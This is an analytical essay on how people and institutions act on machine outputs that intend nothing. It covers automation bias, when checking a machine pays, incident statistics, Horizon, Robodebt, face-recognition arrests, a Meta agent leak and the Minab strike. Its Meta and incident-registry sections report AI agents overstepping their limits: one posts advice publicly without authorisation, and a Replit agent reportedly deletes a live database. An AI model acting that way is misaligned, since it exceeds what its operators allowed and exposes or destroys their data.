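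Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis predated today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experiments hadn't tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, and their results go in the same direction.

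Neither analysis shows what will happen in a particular workplace, because results varied widely between experiments. The pooled averages also combine decisions with creative and written work. In the 2024 analysis, the losses were concentrated in decision tasks (*g* = −0.27), while creation tasks showed a gain (*g* = 0.19) that could be due to chance. Fraud alerts and diagnoses are decision tasks, so the loss is the more relevant result for most of the harms considered so far.

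### When it is reasonable not to check

Following a machine without checking it can be the right decision even for someone who knows that it makes mistakes. Raees and Papangelis give the example of people who take more care over an email to their boss than over judging the mood of a tweet, because a mistake in the email would cost them more. The earlier rule for the clerk's phone call compared the cost of checking with the chance and cost of an error, and assumed that the call would always reveal one. If checks sometimes miss errors, a person should check when

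*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *d* is the chance that a check detects the error. As before, *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *L* is what an undetected error costs the person deciding, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose a phone call to the customer uses £15 of staff time and catches nine errors in ten. A wrongly held payment costs the payments team £500 in complaints and extra work. It costs the customer much more, say £20,000, but the team doesn't pay that. The developers then improve the program, so that the share of its fraud flags that are wrong falls from 10 to 2 per cent:

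| | 10% of flags wrong | 2% of flags wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What a call saves the team, on average | £45 | £9 |
| Does the team call, at £15? | Yes | No |
| Wrong holds, as a share of all flags | 1% | 2% |
| Team's expected cost per flag | £20 | £10 |
| Customer's expected loss per flag | £200 | £400 |

The better program halves the team's costs but doubles the customers' losses. Before the improvement, the team's calls caught nine-tenths of a large number of errors. Now there are far fewer errors, but none are caught because the team has stopped calling. Nobody on the team has become lazy or started to believe the program is infallible. If they had kept calling, each flag would have cost them £16 instead of £10.

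The team stops calling when the program's error rate falls below £15 / (0.9 × £500), or about 3.3 per cent. At that point, wrong holds jump tenfold, from about 0.33 per cent of flags to about 3.3 per cent. They return to their original 1 per cent only when the program's error rate falls to 1 per cent.

Stein argues in the opinion essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right* that greater reliability can worsen automation bias because success makes people careless. The calculation gives a similar result without assuming carelessness, but only over a limited range. A program that is wrong once in 10,000 flags is safer for customers than the original arrangement, even if nobody ever calls.

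The example assumes the team knows the program's error rate. In practice, a team that stops calling also stops finding out how often it is wrong. If the rate rises back to 10 per cent, perhaps because another bank's move to a new system reset its account dates, the team should start calling again but may have no way to know that.

### Is the person who doesn't check at fault?

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, object to automation bias on moral grounds and distinguish two forms. In *weak* automation bias, a person follows the machine without looking at contrary evidence within reach. They consider this a kind of negligence. In *strong* automation bias, the person looks at the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. They call this deference, meaning that the person treats the machine's judgement as more credible than their own simply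 because it comes from the machine.

The clerk who skips the £15 call when 2 per cent of flags are wrong seems to fit the weak form, because she could have got the customer's explanation with one phone call. Yet she made the right choice by the team's own accounts, in which the call is worth only £9. Negligence means taking less care than the situation demands, and the situation includes the customer. If *L* covers everyone's losses, it rises to £20,500 and the call is worth £369. So the clerk can be rational about her team's costs and still negligent towards the customer.

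But Jovchevski and colleagues don't count evidence as accessible if reaching it would be unreasonably costly for the operator, and they don't say how much is unreasonable. One answer is that a check costs too much when *c* exceeds *p* × *d* × *L*, where *L* includes everybody's losses. On these figures, a call costs too much once fewer than about one flag in 1,200 is wrong. If one in 2,000 is wrong, a call costs £15 and saves an average of about £9 across everyone affected. A clerk who doesn't call is then neither irrational nor negligent, even though one flagged customer in every 2,000 still loses her flat.

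Strong automation bias is harder to test this way, because the person has already made the check. Suppose 2 per cent of flags are wrong, and a reassuring detail, such as a long history with the payee, appears with 90 per cent of the wrong flags and 10 per cent of the right ones. Of 2,000 flags, 40 are wrong and 1,960 are right. The detail appears with 36 of the wrong flags and 196 of the right ones. When the clerk sees the detail, the flag is still right about 84 per cent of the time (196 out of 232). If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, she should follow the program despite the evidence against it.

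Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on tasks they can't practically verify. Their use of the pathology experiment is in tension with this. They count 38 assessments as strong automation bias because an expert gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. In another 29, deferring to the AI improved the expert's result. The experts couldn't know in advance which group a case would fall into, so the 38 failures alone can't show that deferring was a mistake. Across all 67 cases, deferring made the result worse more often than better, but the split is close enough to even that chance could explain it.

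A better example is their loan officer, who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy but isn't confident. An AI rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows its training data contained too few gig workers, but follows it because it has usually been right. Here the AI's overall error rate is the wrong value for *p*. If it errs on 2 per cent of all applicants but 30 per cent of gig workers, the officer should use 30 per cent. He has the information to see that, so he has made a mistake in reasoning as well as a moral one.

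People sometimes defer to a machine more than their own judgement seems to warrant. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a game run by Klingbeil and colleagues in which players saw a stranger's record and then decided whether to cooperate with that person. Among players who thought the stranger very likely to let them down, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same encouragement from an expert had no significant effect. Whether the players were wrong to follow the AI's advice depends on what information they could reasonably think it had.

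The paper's main objection to deference would remain even if deference reduced errors. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that organisations put a person in charge of grave decisions so that someone will weigh the reasons that apply to the individual affected. An operator who says "there was evidence against it, but the system is usually right" has given a reason for trusting the system but has not answered that evidence. The researchers hold that an error made this way is morally more troubling than the same error by a fully automatic system. They add that people who act against their own judgement lose some of their autonomy, but concede that part of this argument fails for someone who is unsure and sincerely trusts the machine more.

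A calculation of losses can't refute a claim about what people owe one another, but it can measure the harm of acting on it. If deferring would cut wrong decisions from 3 to 2 per cent, insisting on independent judgement harms one more person in every 100. Some patients or borrowers would surely accept a less attentive official in return for fewer mistakes. The moral objection is more convincing in cases like the loan officer's, where thinking about the individual would also have led to a better decision.

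Relying too little on a machine can also hurt people. Suppose that, after the trouble over the nurse's deposit, the clerk decides to trust her own eye, ignores a correct flag, and lets a fraudster empty a pensioner's account. The pensioner may be no worse off than if the bank had no program, since the clerk would have released the payment anyway. But if the bank had dropped its week-long hold on large transfers to new payees because it now had the program, he is worse off than under the old rule, which would have given him time to stop the payment. He is worse off even though the program was right and had no intentions.

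## What happened when institutions treated machine outputs as facts?

The nurse and the pensioner are invented, and nobody in the experiments went without treatment because of a wrong answer. The claim that much of the AI harm on record occurred without machine intent needs evidence from real incidents.

### Counting incidents by intent

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms involving AI, compiled largely from news reports. Software has labelled many of its entries using a scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which covers what mainly caused each harm and whether it was intentional. In July 2026 the labels covered 988 incidents:

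| Label | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause: AI | 699 | 71% |
| Main cause: human | 281 | 28% |
| Main cause: other or unclear | 8 | 1% |
| Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| Intent other or unclear | 12 | 1% |

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) puts the full database at 1,505 incidents, so these labels leave out about a third. Even if every unlabelled incident were intentional, 37 per cent of the total would still be unintentional.

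The scheme doesn't separate a machine's intent from a person's, so the 57 per cent can't be read as the share of harm without machine intent. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the goal can be anyone's. Cloning a voice to rob a pensioner counts as intentional, although the voice-cloning program has no goal. Even the labels "caused by AI" and "intentional" together don't necessarily mean that the machine had intent. One of the database's own examples of an intentional risk is an AI that someone programmed to deceive. At least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must carry both labels, because only 289 of all the labelled incidents have a main cause other than AI.

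The scheme also has a narrower category, more relevant to machine intent, for AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". It belongs to a group covering system failures, which contains 261 incidents. Of these, 253 are in another category, lack of capability or robustness, so at most 8 of the 988 incidents (less than 1 per cent) can involve a machine's own conflicting goals.

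That figure probably undercounts systems with goals. Each incident gets only one category, so damage done by an agent pursuing a badly chosen objective could easily be classified under "lack of robustness". A case in which a recommender system pushed people towards extreme videos to keep them watching might be classified under toxic content. News reports also rarely establish what a system was optimising. But these errors would have to be very large to overturn the frequency claim.

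According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans, and around half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, voices or video. Harm that nobody intended is therefore a shrinking share of reported incidents, but the share that the machine didn't intend may not be shrinking, since a deepfake generator used for fraud has no intent of its own. The initiative warns that these trends are only indicative, because the reports are voluntary and the software that classifies them makes mistakes, though it agrees with human experts about as well as they agree with each other.

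A second set of MIT figures measures which risks experts have named, not how often harms have occurred. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected these risks from published frameworks, 1,725 of them by the March 2026 version. They attributed 42 per cent to AI and 38 per cent to humans, and classed 35 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional. A robot uprising and a miscalculated benefit can each count as one risk, regardless of how often either has happened.

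*Whose Risks Count?* compiled the largest corpus so far, merging three public databases into 9,001 incidents, and coded where each harm arose. It reports the breakdown for the 1,894 incidents that it matched to companies' securities filings. The harm arose in the system's own outputs or behaviour in 1,107 of these (58 per cent), where people used or encountered the system in 472 (25 per cent), and in the system's wider effects on things like jobs and markets in 315 (17 per cent).

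Those shares don't apply to all 9,001. Malicious use accounts for 43 per cent of the whole corpus but only 8 per cent of the matched incidents, partly because reports of scams often don't name a company. The middle group includes both people who trusted machines too much and people who deliberately turned a working system against someone, so adding the missing scams would probably enlarge it without adding any cases of misplaced trust. The nurse's lost flat would go in the first group, even though a clerk had to act on the score first.

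*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates out the cases in which a person acted on an output. They make up 36 of the registry's 487 records (7 per cent), but 31 of the 184 that involved actual harm (17 per cent). In most of the other records the agent itself acted, as when a coding agent at the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database in 2025.

This doesn't show that acting on an output is unusually dangerous, because security researchers publish flaws in agents before anyone gets hurt, whereas an output that someone acted on becomes news mainly when it has hurt somebody. The registry also excludes the older kind of classifier used to decide eligibility, so it omits many of the scores and matches that officials use.

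None of these collections is a sample of all AI harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes together three quantities. Roughly,

incidents recorded = amount of AI use × harm per use × share of harms reported

If use triples, harm per use halves and reporting doubles, the number of reported incidents triples even though each use has become safer. Databases built from news reports also favour sudden, dramatic events in English over slow and scattered harm. One entry can represent any number of people. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries for conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Together, those entries represented somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations.

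So a government that wrongly bills hundreds of thousands of people may appear as one entry, the same as a single deepfake. The cases below can't correct the counts, because they are famous failures rather than a random sample. But unlike most entries, they come with evidence from courts and public inquiries about what officials knew.

### Horizon

The first two cases did not involve AI in today's sense. Horizon was accounting software, and Robodebt's central calculation was a division. They are relevant here because nobody can attribute a goal to either system.

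The Post Office, a company owned by the British government, began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Fujitsu supplied and ran the system. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as independent businesses, entered each transaction, and Horizon calculated how much money the branch should have:

shortfall = (opening cash + receipts − payments) − cash counted

A shortfall could mean that someone had stolen money or typed a wrong figure, or that Horizon had recorded a transaction wrongly. The calculation gives the same number in all three cases. In 2015, for example, a subpostmaster transferred £8,000 to a small branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. The screen seemed to freeze, so she pressed Enter several times, and Horizon recorded four deliveries. Its records now showed £32,000 delivered, which made the branch look £24,000 short.

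The Post Office treated shortfalls as debts and often as crimes. It could prosecute people without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service, and it prosecuted about 700 between 1999 and 2015. Other authorities brought further prosecutions. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams put the number of people convicted at roughly 1,000 in the first volume of its final report, published in July 2025.

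Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times about shortfalls he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He represented himself, could not show the court where the software had gone wrong, and lost in 2007. The Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran the Post Office branch in West Byfleet, of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison on a 15-month sentence. Fujitsu had by then found a bug that had affected the accounts of about 60 branches. The Post Office's lawyers received a document describing the bug days before her trial, but her defence never saw it.

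There was therefore plenty of contrary evidence, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held almost all of it. Subpostmasters could see little beyond their own totals. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its main expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting after that, but it did not tell the people it had already convicted about his advice.

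The accused subpostmasters brought the problem to light. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them in 2009, and Alan Bates, who had lost his branch, organised a campaign that led 555 claimants to sue the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had treated a figure from an unreliable system as a definite loss, and had in effect left defendants to prove that no loss had occurred. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. The inquiry heard evidence that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them.

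### The presumption that computers work

The law had made Horizon's figures harder to challenge. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission considered this requirement impractical, and Parliament removed it with effect from 2000, just as Horizon was spreading through the branches. Courts in England and Wales then returned to an older common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

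The presumption makes sense for a clock or a set of traffic lights, which usually fail in ways that people notice. Software can get thousands of accounts right and one wrong, with nothing on the screen to distinguish them. If 12,000 branches each produced an account every month, and Horizon showed a false shortfall in one account in 3,000, the system would be 99.97 per cent accurate. That invented error rate would still produce 48 false shortfalls a year, about the number of people the Post Office was prosecuting annually.

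A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault. The prosecution must then prove that the computer was reliable, so in principle the burden of proof never fully shifts to the defendant. In practice, the evidence of faults consists of error logs and bug reports, which the defendant has to know about before asking for them. Castleton was in a worse position because he was fighting a civil claim without a lawyer.

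The presumption does not explain everything. Misra's lawyers contested Horizon's reliability and called their own expert, but the jury still convicted her. The jurors had heard a Fujitsu witness say the system was sound, and they had heard nothing about the bug. Abolishing the presumption would not have helped her much unless the Post Office had also disclosed what it knew.

In a 2020 paper for the Ministry of Justice, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, suggested a way to deal with both problems. A party relying on computer records would first hand over the known bugs, error logs and audit reports. It would have to prove that the system was reliable only if these raised doubts. This would avoid a technical trial over every text message, the outcome the Law Commission had originally worried about.

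The ministry asked for evidence on reform between January and April 2025. It suggested limiting any new rule to software-generated evidence, and excluding both breathalyser readings and material that a device merely records, such as photographs and messages. By the end of 2025 it had not replaced the presumption.

### Robodebt

The Australian government ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Australians on unemployment benefit report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit falls as earnings rise. But the tax office held only annual figures from employers. To compare the two, the scheme divided a person's annual pay by the number of fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

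Take someone who spends half the year unemployed and then gets a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight. He earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, all of them after he has left benefit:

| | 13 fortnights on benefit | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earnings he reported for benefit | A$0 | none due |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The averaged figures make it look as though he hid A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit is A$530 a fortnight and that it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Earnings of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450, so the scheme would calculate a debt of

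13 × A$450 = A$5,850

He owes nothing. The error is the assumption that he earned the same amount all year. The total of A$26,000, the division, and the reports he filed are all correct.

The calculation also produces the same debt for him as for someone who cheated. Suppose another man earned A$2,000 in each of his 13 fortnights on benefit, reported none of it, and didn't work for the rest of the year. He was entitled to no benefit in those fortnights, so he owes 13 × A$530, or A$6,890. His annual pay is also A$26,000, so the scheme would bill him A$5,850 too. A mismatch in annual pay is a fair reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to calculate a debt.

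Officials had previously used mismatches in roughly that way. They investigated selected cases and could require an employer to supply the fortnightly figures. Robodebt instead sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or correct the annual figure, sometimes for work they had done years earlier. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find their payslips, the system averaged the annual figure. The government had previously carried out about 20,000 reviews a year, and at its peak the new scheme started up to 20,000 a week. Debt collectors pursued some of the people who didn't pay.

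The department had the fortnightly reports that recipients had filed at the time, and it still had the power to ask employers. According to the royal commission that Catherine Holmes led, government lawyers also warned the department in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging used this way might not comply with social security law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The department didn't appeal against his decisions or change the scheme, and because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, few other recipients could learn of them.

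When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. In the next case, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that the debt it had calculated for her by averaging had no legal basis, and it abandoned the method. In 2021 the same court found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The court approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

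The commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told the commission about sons who killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

### Arrests after a face match

Unlike the other two systems, face-recognition software is what people now call AI. It is trained to measure how similar two faces are and has no goal concerning who gets arrested. No inquiry as large as those into the other two systems has examined arrests based on its matches, so the evidence comes from court files, settlements and news reports.

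By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had counted eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. That August, *The New York Times* put the number at ten or more, and further cases have emerged since. These are minimum figures, because police often don't tell defendants that software produced their name. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many searches police run and how many arrests follow.

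In February 2025, a woman in Manhattan reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. *The New York Times* reports that police ran a still from a security camera through facial recognition software and got six possible matches, including Trevis Williams, whose photograph was on file. A detective put his picture in a photo line-up, and the woman picked him. Police arrested him in April.

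She had described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall who weighed about 160 pounds. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 230 pounds. His phone's location data put him about 12 miles away at the time. He told detectives that he wasn't the man in the picture, and he spent more than two days in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case in July, after his public defenders gathered the evidence that cleared him.

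A witness had also identified Williams, but a detective who treats that as independent confirmation of the software's match makes the same mistake as the doctor who counted one blood test twice. The software had picked Williams because he looked like the man on camera, so the witness was likely to think so too. In the earlier example of a gallery of 10 million faces, each candidate had only a 4.5 per cent chance of being the right person. The numbers here are invented, but suppose witnesses pick the real culprit from a line-up 60 per cent of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time, being picked raises that 4.5 per cent to 22 per cent. If they pick an innocent lookalike 50 per cent of the time, it rises only to about 5 per cent.

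Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for stealing watches from a shop, after software matched a blurry image to an old driving-licence photograph. The search report carried a warning that the match was a lead and not grounds for arrest. The witness who then picked him from a line-up had seen only the security video, not the theft. The city's police chief said that year that the software, used by itself, would misidentify people 95 to 97 per cent of the time. When the city settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that police would no longer arrest people based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up.

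In March 2026, *The Forum*, a newspaper in Fargo, North Dakota, reported that Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, had spent more than five months in custody after Fargo police used face recognition to link her to a bank fraud. She was held until her lawyer obtained bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

Seven of the eight people harmed in *The Washington Post*'s count were Black. A 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many face-recognition programs produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. A program can have this disparity without any hostile intent, for instance because its developers trained it on too few Black and Asian faces.

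### Acting on an output without believing it

The experiments on automation bias tested whether people believe a machine's wrong answer. Such belief partly explains these three cases. The jury that convicted Misra presumably thought Horizon's figures were right, and the detective who arrested Trevis Williams may also have believed a machine's output.

But an institution can treat an output as a fact even if no one in charge believes it. The Williams inquiry concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate. Australian officials had legal advice that cast doubt on averaging, and under Robodebt often no official looked at a debt before the letter went out. Training people to trust machines less would have done little in either case. The first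 step of the argument, that people act on outputs, therefore applies more widely than the psychology of over-reliance would suggest, because people don't have to believe an output to act on it.

In each case the accused person had to show that the output was wrong. This was most explicit in Robodebt, where someone without payslips got the averaged debt by default. The Post Office treated a shortfall as a loss and kept the error records to itself. In the face recognition cases, the prosecution still had the formal burden of proof, but Trevis Williams and Angela Lipps had to establish where they had been, and Lipps had to do it from a cell. Each time, the institution was better placed to check. Fujitsu had the logs, the department could write to employers, and a New York detective could have compared Williams's height with the description.

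The checking rule discussed earlier helps explain why these institutions didn't check, because it counts only the losses of whoever decides whether to check. The bank in that example lost something when it wrongly held a transfer, but the Post Office and the Australian government often gained from an error, because a false debt brought in money whenever someone paid it. Many subpostmasters made up shortfalls from savings or loans to avoid prosecution. The errors became expensive for the institutions only when the courts intervened years later, and taxpayers ended up covering most of the bill. Police don't collect money from a mistaken arrest, but the person arrested spends the night in jail, not the officer who skipped a phone call to check.

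Officials also had their own reasons to disregard warnings. The Post Office depended on Horizon for its business, and admitting to bugs would have called every earlier conviction into question. Ministers had promised savings of more than A$1 billion from Robodebt, and the royal commission found that the proposal sent to cabinet left out the legal doubts. The motives behind the wrongful arrests are harder to establish. A detective can close a case with a name and a willing witness, but he may also have believed he had the right man.

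Human motives explain much of why the first two scandals lasted so long, but the computer was more than an excuse. Officials needed a number to act on, and they could hardly have invented 433,000 debts by hand. The software produced false figures in bulk, each with a name attached, and subpostmasters and benefit claimants found them very hard to disprove. People went to prison or lost their savings, and this required no intent in Horizon or in a division by 26.

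## If the machine intended nothing, what caused the harm and who answers for it?

Because Horizon had no intentions, the courts and the inquiry had to establish what the software got wrong, who knew about it, and who acted on its figures anyway. That work is far less advanced for two events in 2026, a data exposure at Meta and the American bombing of a school in Minab, Iran. Early accounts of both events blamed AI, but later accounts pointed to people.

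Lawyers often start with the *but-for* test, asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular factor. When someone has acted on an output, it makes sense to apply the test separately to the output, the person who read it, and the procedure that turned the reading into an action, imagining each one changed while the others stay the same.

More than one factor can pass this test. Suppose a program gives wrong advice 10 per cent of the time, its reader accepts wrong advice half the time, and the office's checks miss the resulting mistake 20 per cent of the time. The chance of harm on each occasion is

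0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 1 per cent

Cutting any one of these numbers to zero prevents all the harm, so it makes no sense to ask whether the program caused a third of it. The test shows where someone could have prevented the harm, but deciding who should answer for it also requires judging what each person knew and could have done.

### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the agent posted an answer on the forum without authorisation. An employee followed its advice, and for nearly two hours staff without permission could access systems containing sensitive company and user data. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale.

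The agent did not open those systems itself. Slashdot, quoting The Verge, reports that only the engineer was supposed to see the answer, and that Meta's spokesperson said the agent had taken no technical action beyond posting bad advice, which a human could also have done. An employee acting on that advice exposed the data. The but-for test gives different answers for the agent's unapproved post and the employee's action:

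| What changes | Would the data still have been exposed? |
|---|---|
| The agent posts correct advice, still without approval | Probably not |
| The agent gives the same wrong advice to the engineer alone | Only if the engineer passed it on |
| A colleague posts the same wrong advice | Yes, if the employee trusted it as much |
| The employee tests the advice on a copy of the system first | Probably not |
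| A second person has to approve changes to data access | Not if that person spotted the mistake |

The agent's post would have done no damage if the advice had been right, although headlines called the agent "rogue" because it posted without approval. If the agent had waited for approval, the engineer would have seen the answer first and might have tested it. The engineer might also have pasted it into the forum without reading it, and then the outcome would have been the same. The reports don't show which is more likely.

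The post was labeled as AI-generated, so the employee had some warning. That makes over-reliance plausible, but we would need to know what the employee checked and how often the agent had been right before to establish it. Futurism reads the spokesperson's statement as shifting the blame to humans. The statement could be accurate and still shift blame, since Meta also chose to run the agent and to let one employee's change expose the data.

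This is a weaker example of harm without machine intent than the fraud score, because an agent that answers questions may well have answering them as a goal, although nobody has suggested that it aimed to expose data. The extent of the harm is also uncertain. Meta says that no user data was misused. If that is right, its users faced a risk but may have ended up no worse off. The public evidence is thin. The AI Incident Database's *Meta Internal AI Agent Reportedly Gave Advice That Allegedly Exposed Sensitive Data* describes the whole episode as an allegation and lists a single news report.

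### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies American forces with target data, still listed the building as part of the base.

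AI came under suspicion early. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reported in March that Democratic senators had asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped select the target. On 11 March, *The New York Times* reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible and had used outdated data. A *Washington Post* report carried by *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) also pointed to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime" (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026).

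In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) argued that AI would probably not have made this error, because a closer comparison of satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with the campaign.

By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation had told the Los Angeles Times that old intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to civilian-protection staff and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. The AI was part of the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data. The site entered Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir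 says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

The United States has still not published a finding. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in mid-October a Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing, though other officials said it had been all but complete for months. The most recent published finding by an official body came in September from a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission, whose findings are not legally binding. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission also concluded that the school building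 was the intended point of impact. The missiles therefore hit the building the planners had chosen, and the planners appear to have been wrong about what it was.

### Would anything have saved the school?

The database label is the best-supported cause of the strike. Albergotti's military experts say planners would have removed the site from the target list if they had known it was a school. As far as anyone has reported, the label was not an AI output. The label was correct when the building belonged to the base, and nobody updated it afterwards.

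A warning from Maven might also have prevented the strike, if someone had acted on it. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since given Maven the ability to re-examine intelligence for facts that would rule out a target, and that this has caught some anomalies. Such a check was evidently possible, though we can't know whether it would have caught this error.

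It is less clear what would have happened without Maven. The United States had compiled its target lists over decades, so planners working by hand could have chosen the same site. In 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map. But Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Slower tools might have left planners with a shorter list, but the demand for an overwhelming attack came from the Trump administration.

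A more observant reader would not necessarily have helped. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database. The people who reviewed the target in 2026 may have had less information than the analyst. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a report that they used satellite images around seven years old, which did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with a commercial image from 2018 that shows painted walls and a football pitch, unless the military's images were older or less clear than the report implies.

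Different procedures would have been more likely to prevent the harm. Linking the two systems would have shown planners the analyst's note. Requiring planners to compare every fixed target with recent images and public sources would probably have revealed the school, which had been online for years. Central Command's civilian-harm team might also have questioned the target, but it had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site. Officials were unsure whether such a review would have been enough.

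A pause between missiles might have saved some of the children. Just Security reports that the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first strike and that the second strike hit that room. It is unclear whether anyone in the American chain of command could have known about the move in time. Just Security reports three missiles, while the Los Angeles Times reports two.

### Was it human error?

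The mistake in the September account looks like an error of omission, with staff relying on Maven to flag stale data. But the absence of a warning is evidence only if the software would have given one. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets have stale records:

| | Software flags 90% of stale records | Software doesn't look for stale records |
|---|---|---|
| Stale targets it flags | 18 | 0 |
| Stale targets left among those with no flag | 2 of 982 | 20 of 1,000 |
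| Chance that a target with no flag is stale | 0.2% | 2% |

Staff who wrongly thought they had the first kind of software would underestimate the risk tenfold. They could do so without believing any false statement from the machine, because they would be mistaken about what it checked.

That may have happened at Minab, but over-reliance has not been proven there. The claim comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished report, and they could not explain why staff expected Maven to catch outdated data. To prove over-reliance, investigators would have to show what Maven displayed for this site, who looked at it, and what those people would have checked without Maven.

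In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in international law, objects to the label "human error". She notes that a targeting decision is the last step in a chain of collecting, analysing and classifying intelligence. Software that filters and ranks the intelligence affects what the final reviewer sees, so the reviewer's mistake may partly originate earlier in the chain. The software can quickly pass along old data in a form that looks like fresh analysis, and reviewers may be unable to tell how the software arrived at a classification. She concludes that commanders must verify the reliability of the software as well as the target.

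Her argument about targeting in general is sound, but she applies it to Minab only on the condition that planners used Maven there, which officials described only later. An outdated paper map would also have shaped the reviewer's mistake. Maven may have made things worse if its speed left people less time to check the target, or if its polished output made them think someone had already checked. Just Security raises the second possibility, writing that the AI may have "laundered" an old misclassification into the strike plan.

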